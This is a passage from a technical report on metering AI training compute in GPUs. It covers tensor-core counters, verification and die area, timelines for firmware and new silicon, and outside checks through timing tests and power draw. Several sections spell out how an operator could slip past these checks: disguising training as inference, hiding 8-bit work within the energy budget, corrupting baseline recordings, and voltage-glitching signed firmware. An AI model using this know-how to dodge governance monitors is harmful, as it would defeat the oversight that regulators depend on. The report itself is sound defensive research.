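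Some arithmetic happens outside the tensor cores. Softmax, a step that turns scores into proportions, runs on separate units, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details Rubin architectural optimizations for inference*. The H100's ordinary units reach about 120 trillion 16-bit FLOP per second, or 12 percent of the tensor cores' speed. A developer who avoided the tensor cores to escape a meter would need about eight times as many chips. The switches that connect H100s can also add up values from several GPUs. No counter on a GPU records those additions, but they are a tiny part of a training run.

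Switching to integer arithmetic is a more plausible way around the meter. The H100's tensor cores multiply 8-bit integers as fast as 8-bit floating-point numbers, but Rubin performs only 250 trillion 8-bit integer operations per second, one seventieth of its 8-bit floating-point speed. An integer counter is therefore valuable on the H100 but nearly pointless on Rubin.

### Four events a meter could count

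No single event both tracks training compute closely and stays useful from one chip to the next.

| Event | How well it tracks training compute | How well it survives a new chip or format |
|---|---|---|
| Tensor-core busy cycles | Misses a factor of two on the H100 and nearly nine on Rubin | Well |
| Tensor instructions, by type | Poorly, unless the meter also records matrix sizes | Badly |
| Operations, by number format | Closely, apart from padding | Fairly well, but each new format needs a new entry |
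| Bytes moved between chips | Loosely | Well |

The same instruction can do very different amounts of work, so instruction counts are not as exact as they look next to busy cycles. On the H100, the 16-bit matrix-multiply instruction that Siavashi and colleagues examined produces a block of 64 rows and 8 to 256 columns, with 16 multiply-adds for each result, so one instruction performs between 16,384 and 524,288 FLOP.

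The matrix instructions also change. An answer on NVIDIA's developer forum lists three kinds. In the oldest, a small group of threads issues the instruction. Hopper added one that all four quarters of an SM issue together, and Blackwell added one that a new control unit can spread over two SMs. A meter wired to count only the oldest kind would miss most of the matrix work on a current chip. The busy-cycle counter for the matrix units still works with all three.

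The matrix-unit counter is easy to confuse with the busy-cycle counter in Blackwell's new control unit, which has almost the same name. The control unit's counter can read higher because that unit also handles instructions that involve no multiplication. A meter wired to the wrong counter would give readings that are usually close but sometimes too high.

Bytes are a steadier unit, but the amount of traffic depends on how a developer divides the model among chips. The total can also depend on what the software includes. For example, NVIDIA's DCGM excludes protocol overhead from traffic between GPUs but includes it in traffic to the host.

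Byte counts are more useful as a check on the other totals. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) warns that a developer could do part of a training run elsewhere and bring in the results disguised as ordinary outside data. As a defence, it proposes logging the amount of incoming data and a hash, which is a short fingerprint of the data's contents.

### Whether the counts are right

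Wang and colleagues ran the most direct test on recent NVIDIA chips. They found that NVIDIA's profiling tools collect a separate value from each unit before reporting sums and averages, and worked out how to read those values. On the H20, the sums and averages they calculated from these values matched NVIDIA's exactly for tens of thousands of metrics.

That match shows that the team decoded the data correctly, but not that the hardware counted correctly, because both sets of figures came from the same counts. In a second, independent test, the team wrote a program that kept some SMs busy for longer than others and recorded each SM's active time with the chip's clock. The counters differed from the clock by at most 0.2 percent, and the median error was zero. This is good evidence that the counts of active cycles are accurate, but the team reported no similar check of FLOP counts.

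Converting accurate cycle counts into FLOP adds errors. In an example from NVIDIA's DCGM guide, a test program on an A100, the H100's predecessor, performed about 253 trillion 16-bit FLOP per second while DCGM reported the tensor cores as 93 percent active. Multiplying 93 percent by the A100's peak of 312 trillion gives 290 trillion, which is 15 percent too high. A chip running below its top clock speed would explain a gap like this. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) describes multiplying utilization, time and peak capacity as one way for cloud providers to estimate a customer's usage. Providers that use this method should expect similar errors even with accurate counters.

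Work on ordinary processors shows how people misread counters that may be working properly. *CounterPoint* (Lindsay, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to vague specifications, opaque designs and noise from time-sharing. In its example, a small cache shortens the lookups that turn a program's memory addresses into physical ones. Researchers had assumed that each lookup checks this cache exactly once, so cache misses could never outnumber lookups. On Intel's Haswell processors, misses sometimes did outnumber lookups, probably because the processor merges or abandons some lookups after checking the cache.

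A regulator faces the same risk if a chip maker describes an event as "tensor active" without stating which instructions and cycles it includes. The approach in *CounterPoint* also suggests catching mistakes by testing relationships that must hold between counts. For example, the busy cycles of all the number formats on a tensor core should never add up to more than the elapsed cycles. Such tests need exact counts. In the Haswell work, once 19 events shared the counters, noise made it impossible to tell with 99 percent confidence whether one such relationship had failed.

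*BayesPerf* (Banerjee and Kalbarczyk, 2021) measured that noise. When 35 events shared the counters of an Intel processor, the readings differed from directly measured ones by 58 percent on average. Its statistical correction reduced the average error across its tests from 40.1 to 7.6 percent. That is good for scheduling but still poor for a meter, which could avoid the problem by giving each event its own counter.

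### Storing simple totals and converting them later

A meter could store a permanent total of busy cycles for each number format and let the regulator convert those totals to FLOP. The H100's tensor cores support six formats, including 8-bit integers, so six totals would cover dense work and at most six more would cover sparse work. Twelve 64-bit totals take up 96 bytes.

Suppose the chip in the worked example spent 30,000 of its busy seconds on 16-bit work and 21,840 on 8-bit work. At the table's speeds, it performed 7.3 × 10^19 FLOP. If legislators later decided that an 8-bit operation should count half, the regulator could recalculate that day's total as 5.1 × 10^19 FLOP. This would be impossible if the chip had stored only the combined total, because nobody could separate the two kinds of work.

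NVIDIA's profilers already work this way. Wang and colleagues list 2,785 raw counters for the H100 and about 236,000 metrics that software calculates from them. If a formula is wrong, NVIDIA can correct the software without changing the chips. However, the library that holds the formulas is closed, so the team had to recover them by feeding it test values. In a metering scheme, both the regulator and the companies it regulates would need the formulas in writing.

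The designer still has to choose the simple events well. One safeguard is an extra total for all tensor-core busy cycles, whatever the format. If it exceeds the sum of the separate totals, they have missed some work, and the regulator can count the extra cycles at the chip's fastest speed until somebody explains them. The separate totals also reveal slightly more about a developer's methods than one figure would, which strengthens the case for infrequent reports.

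### New counters with each chip

A chip maker can also change the fixed set of counters whenever it designs a new chip, which is when tensor cores gain new number formats. Tensor cores multiply only the formats built into them, so a program that stores numbers in a newer format has to convert them to a supported one first. A separate counter for each supported format therefore covers everything the tensor cores will do during the chip's life.

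Changes in the law are a weaker argument for flexible counters than they seem, because most disputes about training compute are over which work to include. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) would count data curation and the running of "teacher" models whose outputs train smaller ones, but exclude work done only to reduce risks to society. It also recommends updating thresholds and standards regularly, which suggests that such rules will keep changing. A regulator could change them without changing the counter, because an execution unit does the same multiplication for all of this work.

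A fixed set of counters would be inadequate if legislators switched from counting operations to counting something the set didn't record, such as memory traffic. The five quantities that O'Gara and colleagues propose would cover that case from the start. In practice, though, a large developer may own several generations of chips, and the regulator would need a separate conversion table for each generation.

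### Weights stored on the chip

Converting event counts to FLOP later suits reporting, where a regulator has time to do the arithmetic. A licensed chip must detect when it has reached its limit, so it needs to store a running FLOP total and the weights that convert events into FLOP. To allow corrections to those weights, a designer could put them in a small table that accepts signed updates.

That table would be a new control point. Setting the 8-bit weight to zero would remove all 8-bit work from the total, just as pointing a selector at an idle unit would, even though every fixed counter still worked correctly. Smaller changes would be harder to challenge. Someone who halved the 8-bit weight could say the new value accounted for the lower precision, as US export rules already do.

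The updates therefore need stricter protection than ordinary firmware, such as requiring approval from several countries, as O'Gara and colleagues suggest. The chip could also log each change with the current totals, reject older tables, and apply new weights only to later work. Even then, a regulator that receives only the weighted total has to trust every signer.

Keeping the simple totals next to the weighted one removes most of that dependence. The regulator can recompute the weighted total from the simple ones and detect a false weight as a mismatch, though perhaps only after the chip has done unlicensed work. A licence could also carry its own weights under the same signature, so the chip would need no separate route for updates and changing the weights would require a new licence.

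## Die area, verification effort and time to deployment

A dedicated meter needs transistors to keep separate totals for each number format, and more if it weights, stores or signs them. Chip makers have little room to spare on the die, the piece of silicon that holds the circuits, but the published figures suggest that a meter would displace almost no tensor cores. If it displaced many, that would be a strong reason to reuse the monitors that GPUs already have.

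### How much of the chip a meter takes up

The closest thing to a measurement comes from Almusaddar and colleagues, who wrote the logic of ShadowScope+, their simulated monitor, in a hardware description language. They used a commercial tool to turn it into circuits for a 40-nanometre process and estimated the size of its memory with a separate model. Monitors in every SM added 0.02 percent to the area of a GPU from 2010, or 0.03 percent with the unit that checks the counts. The whole system added 0.28 percent to the power the chip uses for active work, which would be about two watts on an H100, which draws up to 700 watts, if the same share held.

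Much of that area serves purposes other than counting. Each monitor has 288 bits of counters and clock, plus a 2,304-bit buffer that holds finished samples until the chip can move them. A meter that keeps only running totals needs neither the buffer nor the selectors. NVIDIA's SMs already contain comparable monitors, so reusing them saves only about this 0.02 percent.

Petrie's security blocks, which stop the chip when a licence runs out, are much larger. The circuit that checks the licence's signature takes up nearly all of each block, at about 9,000 logic gates, or some 36,000 transistors. Petrie rounds each block up to 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks take 400 million, or 0.5 percent of the H100's 80 billion. A meter that only reports its total needs one signature circuit per chip, but that circuit has to produce signatures, so it needs a secret key and protection against the key's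 extraction. Petrie's blocks need neither because they store only a public key.

Neither figure covers a plain fixed meter. A rough, unpublished estimate starts from the rule of thumb that one bit of a register, with its share of an adder, takes about 50 transistors. A 30-bit counter then takes 1,500 transistors, and six of them, one for each number format the H100's tensor cores support, take 9,000, or roughly 10,000 per SM. The full H100 design has 144 SMs, so the counters need about 1.44 million transistors, or about 0.002 percent of the chip. If the rule of thumb is too low by a factor of ten, the share is still about 0.02 percent.

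| Circuit | What the figure covers | Share of its chip |
|---|---|---|
| ShadowScope+ monitors | Eight configurable counters, selectors and a buffer in each SM | 0.02% |
| ShadowScope+ with its checking unit | The same, plus one unit that compares counts with a reference | 0.03% |
| 10,000 security blocks | Signature checks, allowances and the logic they control | 0.5% |
| Six fixed counters per SM (rough estimate) | Registers and adders only | 0.002% |

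The last row favours the fixed meter because it leaves out the wiring, storage and signing. Signals from the tensor cores have to cross the most crowded part of the chip, where a badly placed wire can delay a neighbouring signal that must arrive within one clock cycle. Petrie would put security blocks where timing is less tight, but concedes that thousands of them could still complicate the layout. A counter has to connect to the units it measures, so the designer has less choice about where to put it. However, its signals can arrive late, because a pulse that reaches the register twenty cycles after the work still adds the right amount.

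Storing the total is harder. Makers of leading-edge chips generally can't put flash memory on the same silicon as the logic, so a total kept in flash would need a separate chip and a protected link between the two. An alternative is antifuses, tiny elements that a circuit can set once and never clear, which Petrie proposes for counting licences. A meter could set one for every 10^19 FLOP. At the H100's peak of about 10^15 FLOP per second, it would set one every 2.8 hours and use fewer than 16,000 in five years. Software couldn't lower such a total. But setting an antifuse takes a high voltage from a source outside the security block, and Petrie notes that an attacker might be able to disable that source.

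Signing adds little die area or verification effort if the meter uses the security hardware that the H100 already has for signing reports about itself. It adds more of both if a regulator wants a separate module that NVIDIA's firmware can't access.

In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne guess that governance hardware starts to burden developers when it adds 1 to 2 percent to costs in ordinary circumstances, or 5 percent where regulation requires it. Even the 10,000 security blocks add less than that in silicon area. Area is therefore not a reason to choose between fixed counters and existing monitors, and there are stronger objections to new counters than the space they take up.

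### Checking that the count is right

Even a tiny circuit can take a long time to check. Siemens EDA's *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) surveyed people who design and check chips. Only 5 percent of those working on custom chips said the first manufactured version was good enough for production, down from 14.4 percent in 2024, and most projects needed several versions. Verification, which means checking a design against its specification, took about half of project time, and most projects were running late. Siemens EDA sells verification tools, and many of its 320 custom-chip respondents work on AI accelerators, so the results may not represent the whole industry. However, they do cover the kind of project that would have to add a meter.

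Engineers mostly check a design by simulation, running test programs on a software model and comparing the results with the specification. *Between Spark and Silicon* (Wang, 2026) points out that a passing simulation shows only how the design behaves in the cases that were run. Formal tools go further by reasoning mathematically about the design. A bounded check, for example, can rule out any error within, say, the first 200 clock cycles after a reset. It would not catch an overflow error in a 30-bit counter, which takes about a billion cycles to overflow when adding one per cycle.

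An unbounded proof covers every cycle, and for a fixed counter it is short. It must show that the register's next value equals its present value plus the amount arriving on the event wire. Because this rule relates each cycle only to the next, the tool can prove it for all cycles by checking a single step from an arbitrary starting value.

A configurable counter has more states than a fixed one. In ShadowScope+, 24 selector bits per SM give 16.8 million possible settings, before counting the window length or whether the counters are running. The eight selectors work independently, though, so an engineer can check 64 connections one at a time, which is much less work than checking every setting. A lock bit is also easy to prove correct on its own, since it adds another rule about a single step, that the settings don't change while the lock is set.

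A lock on an existing performance monitor can leave gaps at start-up, during power saving and through debugging ports. Ruling them out means checking start-up code, power management and firmware, which together are far larger than the counter and change with every release. A fixed counter that no software can write to avoids most of this work, but both designs still need checks on the parts that handle power loss and read out the total.

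*VSpector* (2026) describes a bug in XiangShan, an open-source processor built to the RISC-V standard, that lets a software write suppress a counter's overflow interrupt. The project has since confirmed the bug. When a counter overflows, the processor is supposed to raise an interrupt, a signal that makes software stop and deal with the event. XiangShan sends the request as a pulse lasting one clock cycle. If software writes to the register of pending interrupts during that cycle, the write overrides the pulse and the request is lost, even if the write concerned a different interrupt. The counter's overflow flag stays set, which blocks further requests.

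If a meter's firmware relied on that interrupt to add 4.3 billion to a running total each time a 32-bit counter overflowed, one lost pulse would leave the total 4.3 billion too low, and later overflows would also go uncounted until something cleared the flag. Comparing the processor with a reference simulator, a common way to find such errors, would not have worked here because the counters in question always read zero in both simulators the paper examines. This bug could not occur in a counter that has no interrupt or write path and is wide enough never to overflow.

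### Counters that counted wrongly

Dedicated fixed counters can still miscount. AMD's early Zen processors have one for completed instructions, and AMD's list of known errors, or errata, warns that it may be inaccurate. In 2020 Linux kernel developers changed the kernel to enable the counter only on chips without the error. In 2025 the *x86/cpu/amd* patch had to repair that workaround. On affected chips, the patch clears the counter's enable bit and marks the feature as unavailable to other software.

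So the remedy for a faulty fixed counter was not to use it. AMD had recommended something similar long before. In a revision guide for an Athlon processor, AMD (2002) listed unusual conditions under which a counter could miss instructions, suggested gathering counts on an unaffected version of the chip, and gave the status as "No fix planned".

If one event is counted incorrectly, software can sometimes switch a configurable counter to another. According to a 2025 exchange about the Linux kernel's *perf/x86/amd/core* code, one event on AMD's Zen chips misses some failed lookups in the instruction cache, but another records them properly. The companion event, which counts all lookups, has no suitable replacement. AMD never published an erratum for the first Zen generation, so anyone who used those counters on it would have had to discover the problem by experiment.

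These cases weaken the argument for fixed counters more than its supporters usually acknowledge. The short proof about a counter establishes that it adds up the pulses it receives, but not that the tensor core sends a pulse every time it works. The pulse comes from inside a large, complicated unit, where a replayed or cancelled instruction can easily produce one pulse too many or too few. A fixed counter and a configurable one connected to the same wire would both record that error. According to *BayesPerf*, some processors overcount certain events, and a meter with this fault would attribute work to honest owners that they never did.

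A dedicated meter can keep the number of signals small. Lindsay and colleagues found that the number of documented events on x86 processors grew more than tenfold between 2009 and 2019, and that there are now thousands. A chip maker cannot give each of thousands of events the attention that a legal limit would deserve, but it can do so for six or twelve. Keeping the number small also helps if the existing monitor is reused, since a chip maker could choose a dozen of its events, verify those thoroughly and publish exact definitions.

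The definitions should come from someone other than the design team. Wang warns that a designer, human or AI, can misread a requirement and then write tests that confirm the misreading. "Tensor core busy" is easy to misread because it is unclear whether a cycle counts as busy when the unit is waiting for data halfway through a multiplication.

Testing finished chips catches some of what this misses. A laboratory can test both reused monitors and new counters by running matrix multiplications of known size and comparing the count with the calculated number of operations. The tests should include unusual cases such as crashes, interrupted programs and rapid changes of clock speed, since the old Athlon counter failed only in such cases.

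### Matching the chip to its design

Testing could be enough for a regulator that trusts NVIDIA, but not for a foreign government, because a chip that counts correctly in every test may contain a hidden circuit that no test will trigger. For example, the circuit might pause the meter whenever the chip processes one particular 128-bit number. Whoever planted the circuit would know the number, but nobody would find it by trying values at random.

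Finding such a circuit requires access to the design. An outsider first has to read the meter's source code and check that it contains no such circuit. A formal tool can then check that the detailed circuit the factory works from is equivalent to that source code. As a last step, Petrie suggests taking apart a random sample of finished chips and imaging the layers to look for unauthorised changes.

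An inspector can detect widespread tampering by examining a few chips. Suppose a developer needs to alter half of its 10,000 chips, and an inspector picks five at random. The chance that all five are clean is 0.5^5, or about 3 percent. If only one chip in twenty were altered, the inspector would need to examine 59 to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. A flaw built into the factory's masks, the templates that print the circuits, would be in every chip, so examining one could be enough. But the inspector has to choose the chips, the examination destroys them, and the images must be sharp enough to compare features a few nanometres across with a drawing.

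The designs differ greatly in how much an auditor has to read and image. Petrie and Aarne warn that governance hardware spread deeply through a chip is hard for outsiders to audit, and suggest confining it to dedicated blocks whose design the manufacturer can publish. A fixed meter, with about 10,000 transistors in each SM and a central register, can largely meet that condition. But its event wires run into proprietary tensor cores, and an auditor would need to see enough of those cores to know that each wire starts in the right place.

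With a locked monitor, the auditor has to examine the selectors, every route that can write to them, the start-up code and the firmware that keeps the total, then repeat part of that work after each firmware release. NVIDIA would have to disclose much more of its chip, and Petrie and Aarne expect auditors to find firmware on a proprietary chip harder to verify than a dedicated processor. I think this is the best argument for new counters, but it matters only to a government that doesn't already trust the vendor.

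### Years for new silicon, less for firmware

A government that required new hardware in AI chips would have to wait years for it to be widely deployed. CNAS estimated in January 2024 that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to build a hardened security module into data-center chips, and Ansari reports that it would take a further four years before enough chips had it. Petrie and Aarne allow one to four years to change all the leading designs. They allow another 2.7 to 3.9 years after a new generation launches for the old one to stop being useful for frontier work, based on Epoch AI's data on installed NVIDIA chips.

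*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives more optimistic estimates of two to five years for new chips, including the time for them to saturate the stock, and one to three years for adding a secure processor in a tamper-proof enclosure to existing chips or servers.

| Route | Estimated time | Finished if work starts in January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Secure processor added to existing chips or servers | 1–3 years | 2028–2030 |
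| New chips, optimistic estimate | 2–5 years | 2029–2032 |
| New chips, estimate based on installed NVIDIA chips | 3.7–7.9 years | Late 2030 to late 2034 |
| New chips with a hardened security module | 5.5–8 years | Mid-2032 to the end of 2034 |

These estimates cover more than a counter. The CNAS range includes protection against physical tampering, which CNAS calls the main technical challenge. A plain fixed counter would need much less work, but it would still have to wait for the next chip whose design isn't finished, and for factories to build that chip. AI design tools won't remove that wait. Wang cites a claim by the design-software company Synopsys that checked design code can be produced up to 50 times faster, but notes that this measures one stage, not the delivery of a chip.

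Replacing the old chips could also take longer than estimated. Petrie and Aarne's figure depends on total computing power continuing to grow quickly, so that new chips soon provide most of it. Demand has been high enough to keep old chips in use too. CNAS (2026) cites analyses showing that the H100, a 2023 chip, costs more to rent now than it did several years ago.

Even a small share of chips without meters is enough to make a threshold rule unenforceable. If installed capacity doubled every year and every new chip had a meter, an eighth of capacity would still lack one after three years. About 10,000 H100s can cross the EU's threshold in a month, and they would be only a small part of that eighth. Regulators would have to keep estimating the use of older chips by other means, or restrict what their owners may do with them.

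Firmware avoids the replacement problem because an update can reach chips already in data centers. CNAS recommends it as the short-term stage, along with early forms of licensing on exported chips. Nobody has published an estimate for firmware that only signs usage totals. For the mechanisms it describes overall, CNAS expects deployment to take months at best and most likely years. NVIDIA already signs firmware for the H100, and the chip's continuously running counters come close to what a meter needs. Months therefore looks plausible for usage reporting, unless NVIDIA's engineers find a hardware obstacle that outsiders can't see.

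The firmware update needs NVIDIA's signature and an operator willing to install it. Signed firmware is still open to physical attack. Petrie and Aarne describe how someone can load altered firmware and disturb the chip's voltage at the instant it checks the signature, so that an unprotected chip accepts the altered code. The attack requires physical access to each chip, so it is poorly suited to 5,000 chips but usable on a few.

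Petrie and Aarne wanted governance hardware ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for the data centers that companies plan to build between 2025 and 2030. New counters have missed that date. A chip maker could still add them to the next design that is open to changes, before any law requires them, and CNAS notes that governments need not use such features as soon as chips have them. The counters would take up a trivial amount of die area, but they might meet political resistance, since buyers could reasonably ask why their chips contained dormant counters.

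### What a mistake costs

Fixing a fault in a fixed counter before production often costs little. Most chip projects go through several versions anyway, so engineers can include the correction with others. A small correction may require changes to only some of the wiring layers. The team still has to recheck the result, and Wang warns that a one-line change in the design code can alter placement and timing across a chip.

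After the chips are sold, nobody can repair the circuit. The manufacturer can correct the design, pay for new masks, wait months for the factory and sell better chips to the next customer, but the chips already in data centers keep the fault. It may not correct the design at all, because a GPU that multiplies matrices correctly but miscounts the operations is still a working GPU commercially, and a company with customers waiting has little reason to delay it to fix a regulator's meter. AMD's "No fix planned" was a sensible decision about a profiling tool. A law that relied on meters would have to treat chips that miscount as defective, for example by denying certification to a generation whose meter fails.

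Engineers can fix a firmware mistake by changing the code, then testing, signing and distributing an update. This doesn't involve a factory, and the update can reach every chip that runs the old version. Chips with rollback protection store a minimum version number and reject anything older, so once a chip has been updated, its owner can't go back to the old firmware. Until then, the old firmware still runs and its signature is still valid.

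A vendor that can update its meters can also introduce a mistake, or a deliberate change, into millions of meters that were previously correct, which no update can do to a fixed counter. If a fixed counter has a steady error, a regulator can allow for it when reading the figures. If programmers can trigger the error at will, the only remedies are to restrict those chips or to measure their use some other way.

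## Measuring usage without trusting the chip's own counters

Every design described so far takes its number from inside the chip, so a government that suspects a planted flaw has no second figure to compare it with. It could get one in three ways. A separate processor can calculate the FLOP from the computation a developer declares, a remote party can time the chip on set tasks, and an inspector can measure the electricity it draws. Only the first comes close to a FLOP count, and it may still rely on the chip's own counters for part of that count.

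### Counting from the declared computation

In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne put the guarantee processor on the path that data and instructions take into the chip, a position they call an interlock. In the most ambitious version, the developer declares each operation, such as a multiplication of two matrices, and the FLOP count can be calculated from the matrices' sizes. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices takes 2 × 4,096^3 floating-point operations, or about 1.4 × 10^11.

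The guarantee processor recomputes a random part of each result to catch false declarations. Checking one number in that product takes only about 8,200 operations. Petrie and Aarne suggest a processor fast enough to double-check one of the 192 SMs in a Blackwell chip.

Recomputation reveals declared work that the chip didn't do. Detecting undeclared work requires all data entering the chip to pass through the interlock. The version that outside companies could build soonest replaces the network card, but it would miss data that GPUs in the same server exchange over NVLink. It could also read the GPU's memory directly, though a skilled attacker might falsify what it reads.

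Adding up totals from many chips can count the same work twice. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 FLOP and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. If each chip kept one running total, B would report 3,000, and A would add that to its own 2,000 and get 5,000, when the two chips performed only 3,000.

The proposed remedy is to send data with a log that has a separate entry for every chip whose work could have influenced that data. The receiving processor adds any entries its own log lacks, and where both logs list the same chip, it keeps the larger number. A's log would then show 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B. A log covering a million chips takes about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes that chips exchange during training.

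This tells a regulator how much compute went into a particular model, which no meter on a single chip can do. It misses work whose results never leave a chip, such as failed attempts to generate synthetic training data. Petrie and Aarne suggest a waiting period before any chip accepts unexplained data, to slow a developer who disguises the results of earlier runs as outside data. They calculate that with a limit of 10^26 FLOP per run and a three-month wait, reaching 10^27 FLOP would take at least 30 months.

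The weak point of the multi-chip scheme is each chip's own entry. The scheme assumes that the guarantee processor already has a count of the FLOP its chip has performed, and the suggested sources are performance counters, the program code or power use. If the designer picks the counters, the scheme is only as reliable as those counters. Deriving the entry from declared operations avoids that problem, but Petrie and Aarne expect the declaration language and its checks to take about 20 person-years, within a project costing $10 million to $100 million. They also estimate that encrypting everything an H100 sends over NVLink would use about 3 percent of the chip's computing power.

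### Timing a chip that nobody trusts

A remote party can learn something about how a GPU is being used even if the operator has altered both the GPU and the host computer. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues send the GPU tasks whose answers are easy to check, and measure how long each answer takes. If other work is using the same circuits, the answer arrives late.

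Three of their four tests time a computation. In the first, the GPU searches for an input that produces a rare kind of output. In the second, it works through a long chain of steps that it can't do in parallel. The third multiplies 32,768 × 32,768 matrices, which keeps the tensor cores busy. The team ran the first two on a T4 and the third on an H100, and all three slowed down when a language model was running on the same chip. The search time depends on luck, so the first test needs many samples to detect other work on the chip. The second test's timing is much more regular.

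In the fourth test, the tester fills much of the GPU's memory with random data and, at unpredictable moments, asks for a result that requires reading scattered pieces of it. On an H100 with 60 GB of such data, the answer took over 350 milliseconds longer when the data was in the host's memory than when it was in the GPU's memory. A 72-billion-parameter language model didn't fit beside the test data, so some of the data moved to the host and the answers became noticeably slower.

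The memory test hardly slows other work, but it occupies three quarters of the 80 GB of memory on a standard H100. It would therefore be better suited to chips that are supposed to be idle under an agreement than to chips in service. The other three tests run continuously and draw noticeable extra power, and the search and the chain also slow down legitimate work.

None of the tests can replace a counter. A late answer suggests that something else was using the chip but doesn't show how many FLOP it used, and Monfared and colleagues didn't measure how often the tests raise false alarms or miss real use. An operator might also answer from a spare GPU. The team proposes a fingerprint based on tiny rounding differences, but it identifies the GPU model, not the individual chip.

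### Clamping a sensor to the power cable

An inspector with physical access to the hardware can measure usage without relying on the chip to report it. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one H200, a version of the H100 with more memory, and recorded 930 five-second traces of 17 language models and 25 other workloads. A classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy on models that weren't in its training data. Training stands out mainly when the chip updates the model's parameters, because memory speed limits that step and the current dips.

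They then disguised training as inference in four ways, which reduced training speed by 28 to 69 percent in the models they timed. When tested on each disguise after training on the others, a classifier caught three of the four at least 99 percent of the time. The fourth hid brief updates to a small set of added parameters within long stretches of inference. The classifier caught it 48 to 88 percent of the time, and at least 98 percent of the time once the researchers added a rule that looks for the dip.

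These signals come from a sensor the inspector owns, but this classifier, like the NVML one, produces a label rather than a total. Its 30 measurements leave out the absolute size of the current, and the probe doesn't register steady current.

A label can still expose a crude falsification, such as a busy chip whose counter shows almost no work. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a check that compares the current only with what the operator's declared work should produce. The check was trained on recordings of permitted work on an H200, including idling. It flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second windows that contained training and found all 188 training episodes hidden inside declared inference, half of them within three seconds.

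The operator could corrupt the recordings, because the inspector makes them on the operator's chips. Kimpson added 18 windows of training, 90 seconds in all, to the 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm threshold. The check then missed every window of one disguised training run and raised no extra alarms on permitted work. It still caught undisguised training, so an inspector who tested it that way would think it was working. If the recordings merely leave out some permitted work, the failure is more obvious, because the check raises alarms whenever that work runs. The experiments used one GPU and a small model. A company serving dozens of models would have to record all of them.

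Metering a whole building's power supply is easier than putting a probe on every GPU. Large training runs alternate between computing and exchanging results about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, found that a meter taking two readings a second could detect at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs, with false alarms 1 percent of the time. Operators could hide a run only by greatly varying the work in each step, which in small experiments took 93 to 267 percent more compute to train a model equally well. These results come from simulated power data, and other work with a similar rhythm also sets off the detector.

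A utility's ordinary records would reveal much less. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) puts the draw of 10,000 H100s at about 10 megawatts, which isn't enough to distinguish an AI data center from other large customers. The utility also has to cooperate, and an operator can generate its own power.

### Checking a count against the energy used

Energy use is a more direct test of a counter. Every operation uses energy, so a chip whose counter reads too low will draw more than its reported work explains. An inspector's chance of noticing depends on how well they know the energy used per operation. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured this on A100s in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* It ranged from 0.79 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for 8-bit multiplications by zero to 19.5 for 32-bit operations on the numbers that required the most energy. At 16 bits it ranged from 1.10 to 2.19,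 depending mostly on the numbers being multiplied.

Suppose an A100 uses one kilowatt-hour, or 3.6 million joules, on 16-bit matrix multiplication. Dividing by the two figures for energy per operation gives between 1.6 × 10^18 and 3.3 × 10^18 operations. A counter that shows 10^18 is therefore wrong, but a chip that performed 3.3 × 10^18 could report half as many and pass. An inspector who doesn't know the number format has to accept anything from 1.8 × 10^17 to 4.6 × 10^18, a 25-fold range. Recording 16-bit work as 32-bit work would therefore hide much more than omitting some operations.

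Kimpson and colleagues also worked out how much undeclared computation could run alongside declared work without using a suspicious amount of energy. They assume that the inspector trusts the power meter and has confirmed by other means that the declared work ran, and ran at 16 bits. The hidden work uses 8-bit integers, which cost as little as 0.51 picojoules per extra operation and run twice as fast. If the declared work takes up a share *h* of the chip's 16-bit capacity, the hidden work, measured in the same units, has to stay under two limits:

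energy limit = 2.14*h* + 0.26

time limit = 2 × (1 − *h*)

The inspector has to allow 2.19 picojoules for each declared operation, though the operation may have used only 1.10. The remaining 1.09 picojoules could power 1.09 ÷ 0.51 = 2.14 hidden operations at 0.51 picojoules each. The 0.26 arises because the inspector knows the chip's background power only to within about 41 watts. The time limit exists because the declared work leaves only a share 1 − *h* of the chip's time free.

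The two limits meet at *h* = 0.42, where the hidden work reaches 1.16 times the chip's full 16-bit capacity. A counter could report 42 percent of capacity when the chip had done nearly four times as many operations as that, and the energy reading alone wouldn't prove the report wrong. This worst case assumes that every uncertainty favours the cheater. In a test, the researchers hid work equal to 41 percent of capacity beside declared work equal to 22 percent, using no more energy than an honest run could have used.

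Further knowledge shrinks the hiding place. Each row of the table keeps the conditions above it.

| What the inspector knows | Most hidden work, as a share of 16-bit capacity |
|---|---|
| The declared work ran at 16 bits | 116% |
| What that work costs in energy, from re-running it at the same clock speed | 34% |
| The hidden work costs at least as much per operation as two measured language-model components | 7.1% |
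| The chip stayed loaded and working throughout | 5.9% |

The last figure would be good enough for most purposes, but an inspector can't reach it today. Kimpson and colleagues say there is no deployable way to observe the clock speed of an operator's chip, and that without one, re-running the work leaves the limit at about 100 percent. An antenna might pick up the clock, since circuits radiate at the frequency they run at, but the team left that for later work. They also argue that frontier training at 8-bit integer precision is unlikely. If the hidden work has to be 16-bit, the worst case in the first row falls to 66 percent.

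The first and last rows are far apart at the scale of a training run. Ten thousand A100s have a 16-bit capacity of about 8.1 × 10^24 operations a month. If every chip hid as much as the first row allows, the total would be 9.4 × 10^24, just short of the EU's threshold. Under the last row it would be 4.8 × 10^23. Multiplying the single-chip limit may overstate how well an inspector could detect hidden use, because nobody has yet worked out the limit for many chips behind one meter, which would also register cooling. The A100 figures come from laboratory measurements with the GPU's built-in energy counter. A real inspection would need an outside meter, which would have its own errors.

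An energy check could catch a counter that somebody has switched off or set to report a small fraction of actual usage, but not one that leaves out a tenth of the work.

### Combining the measurements

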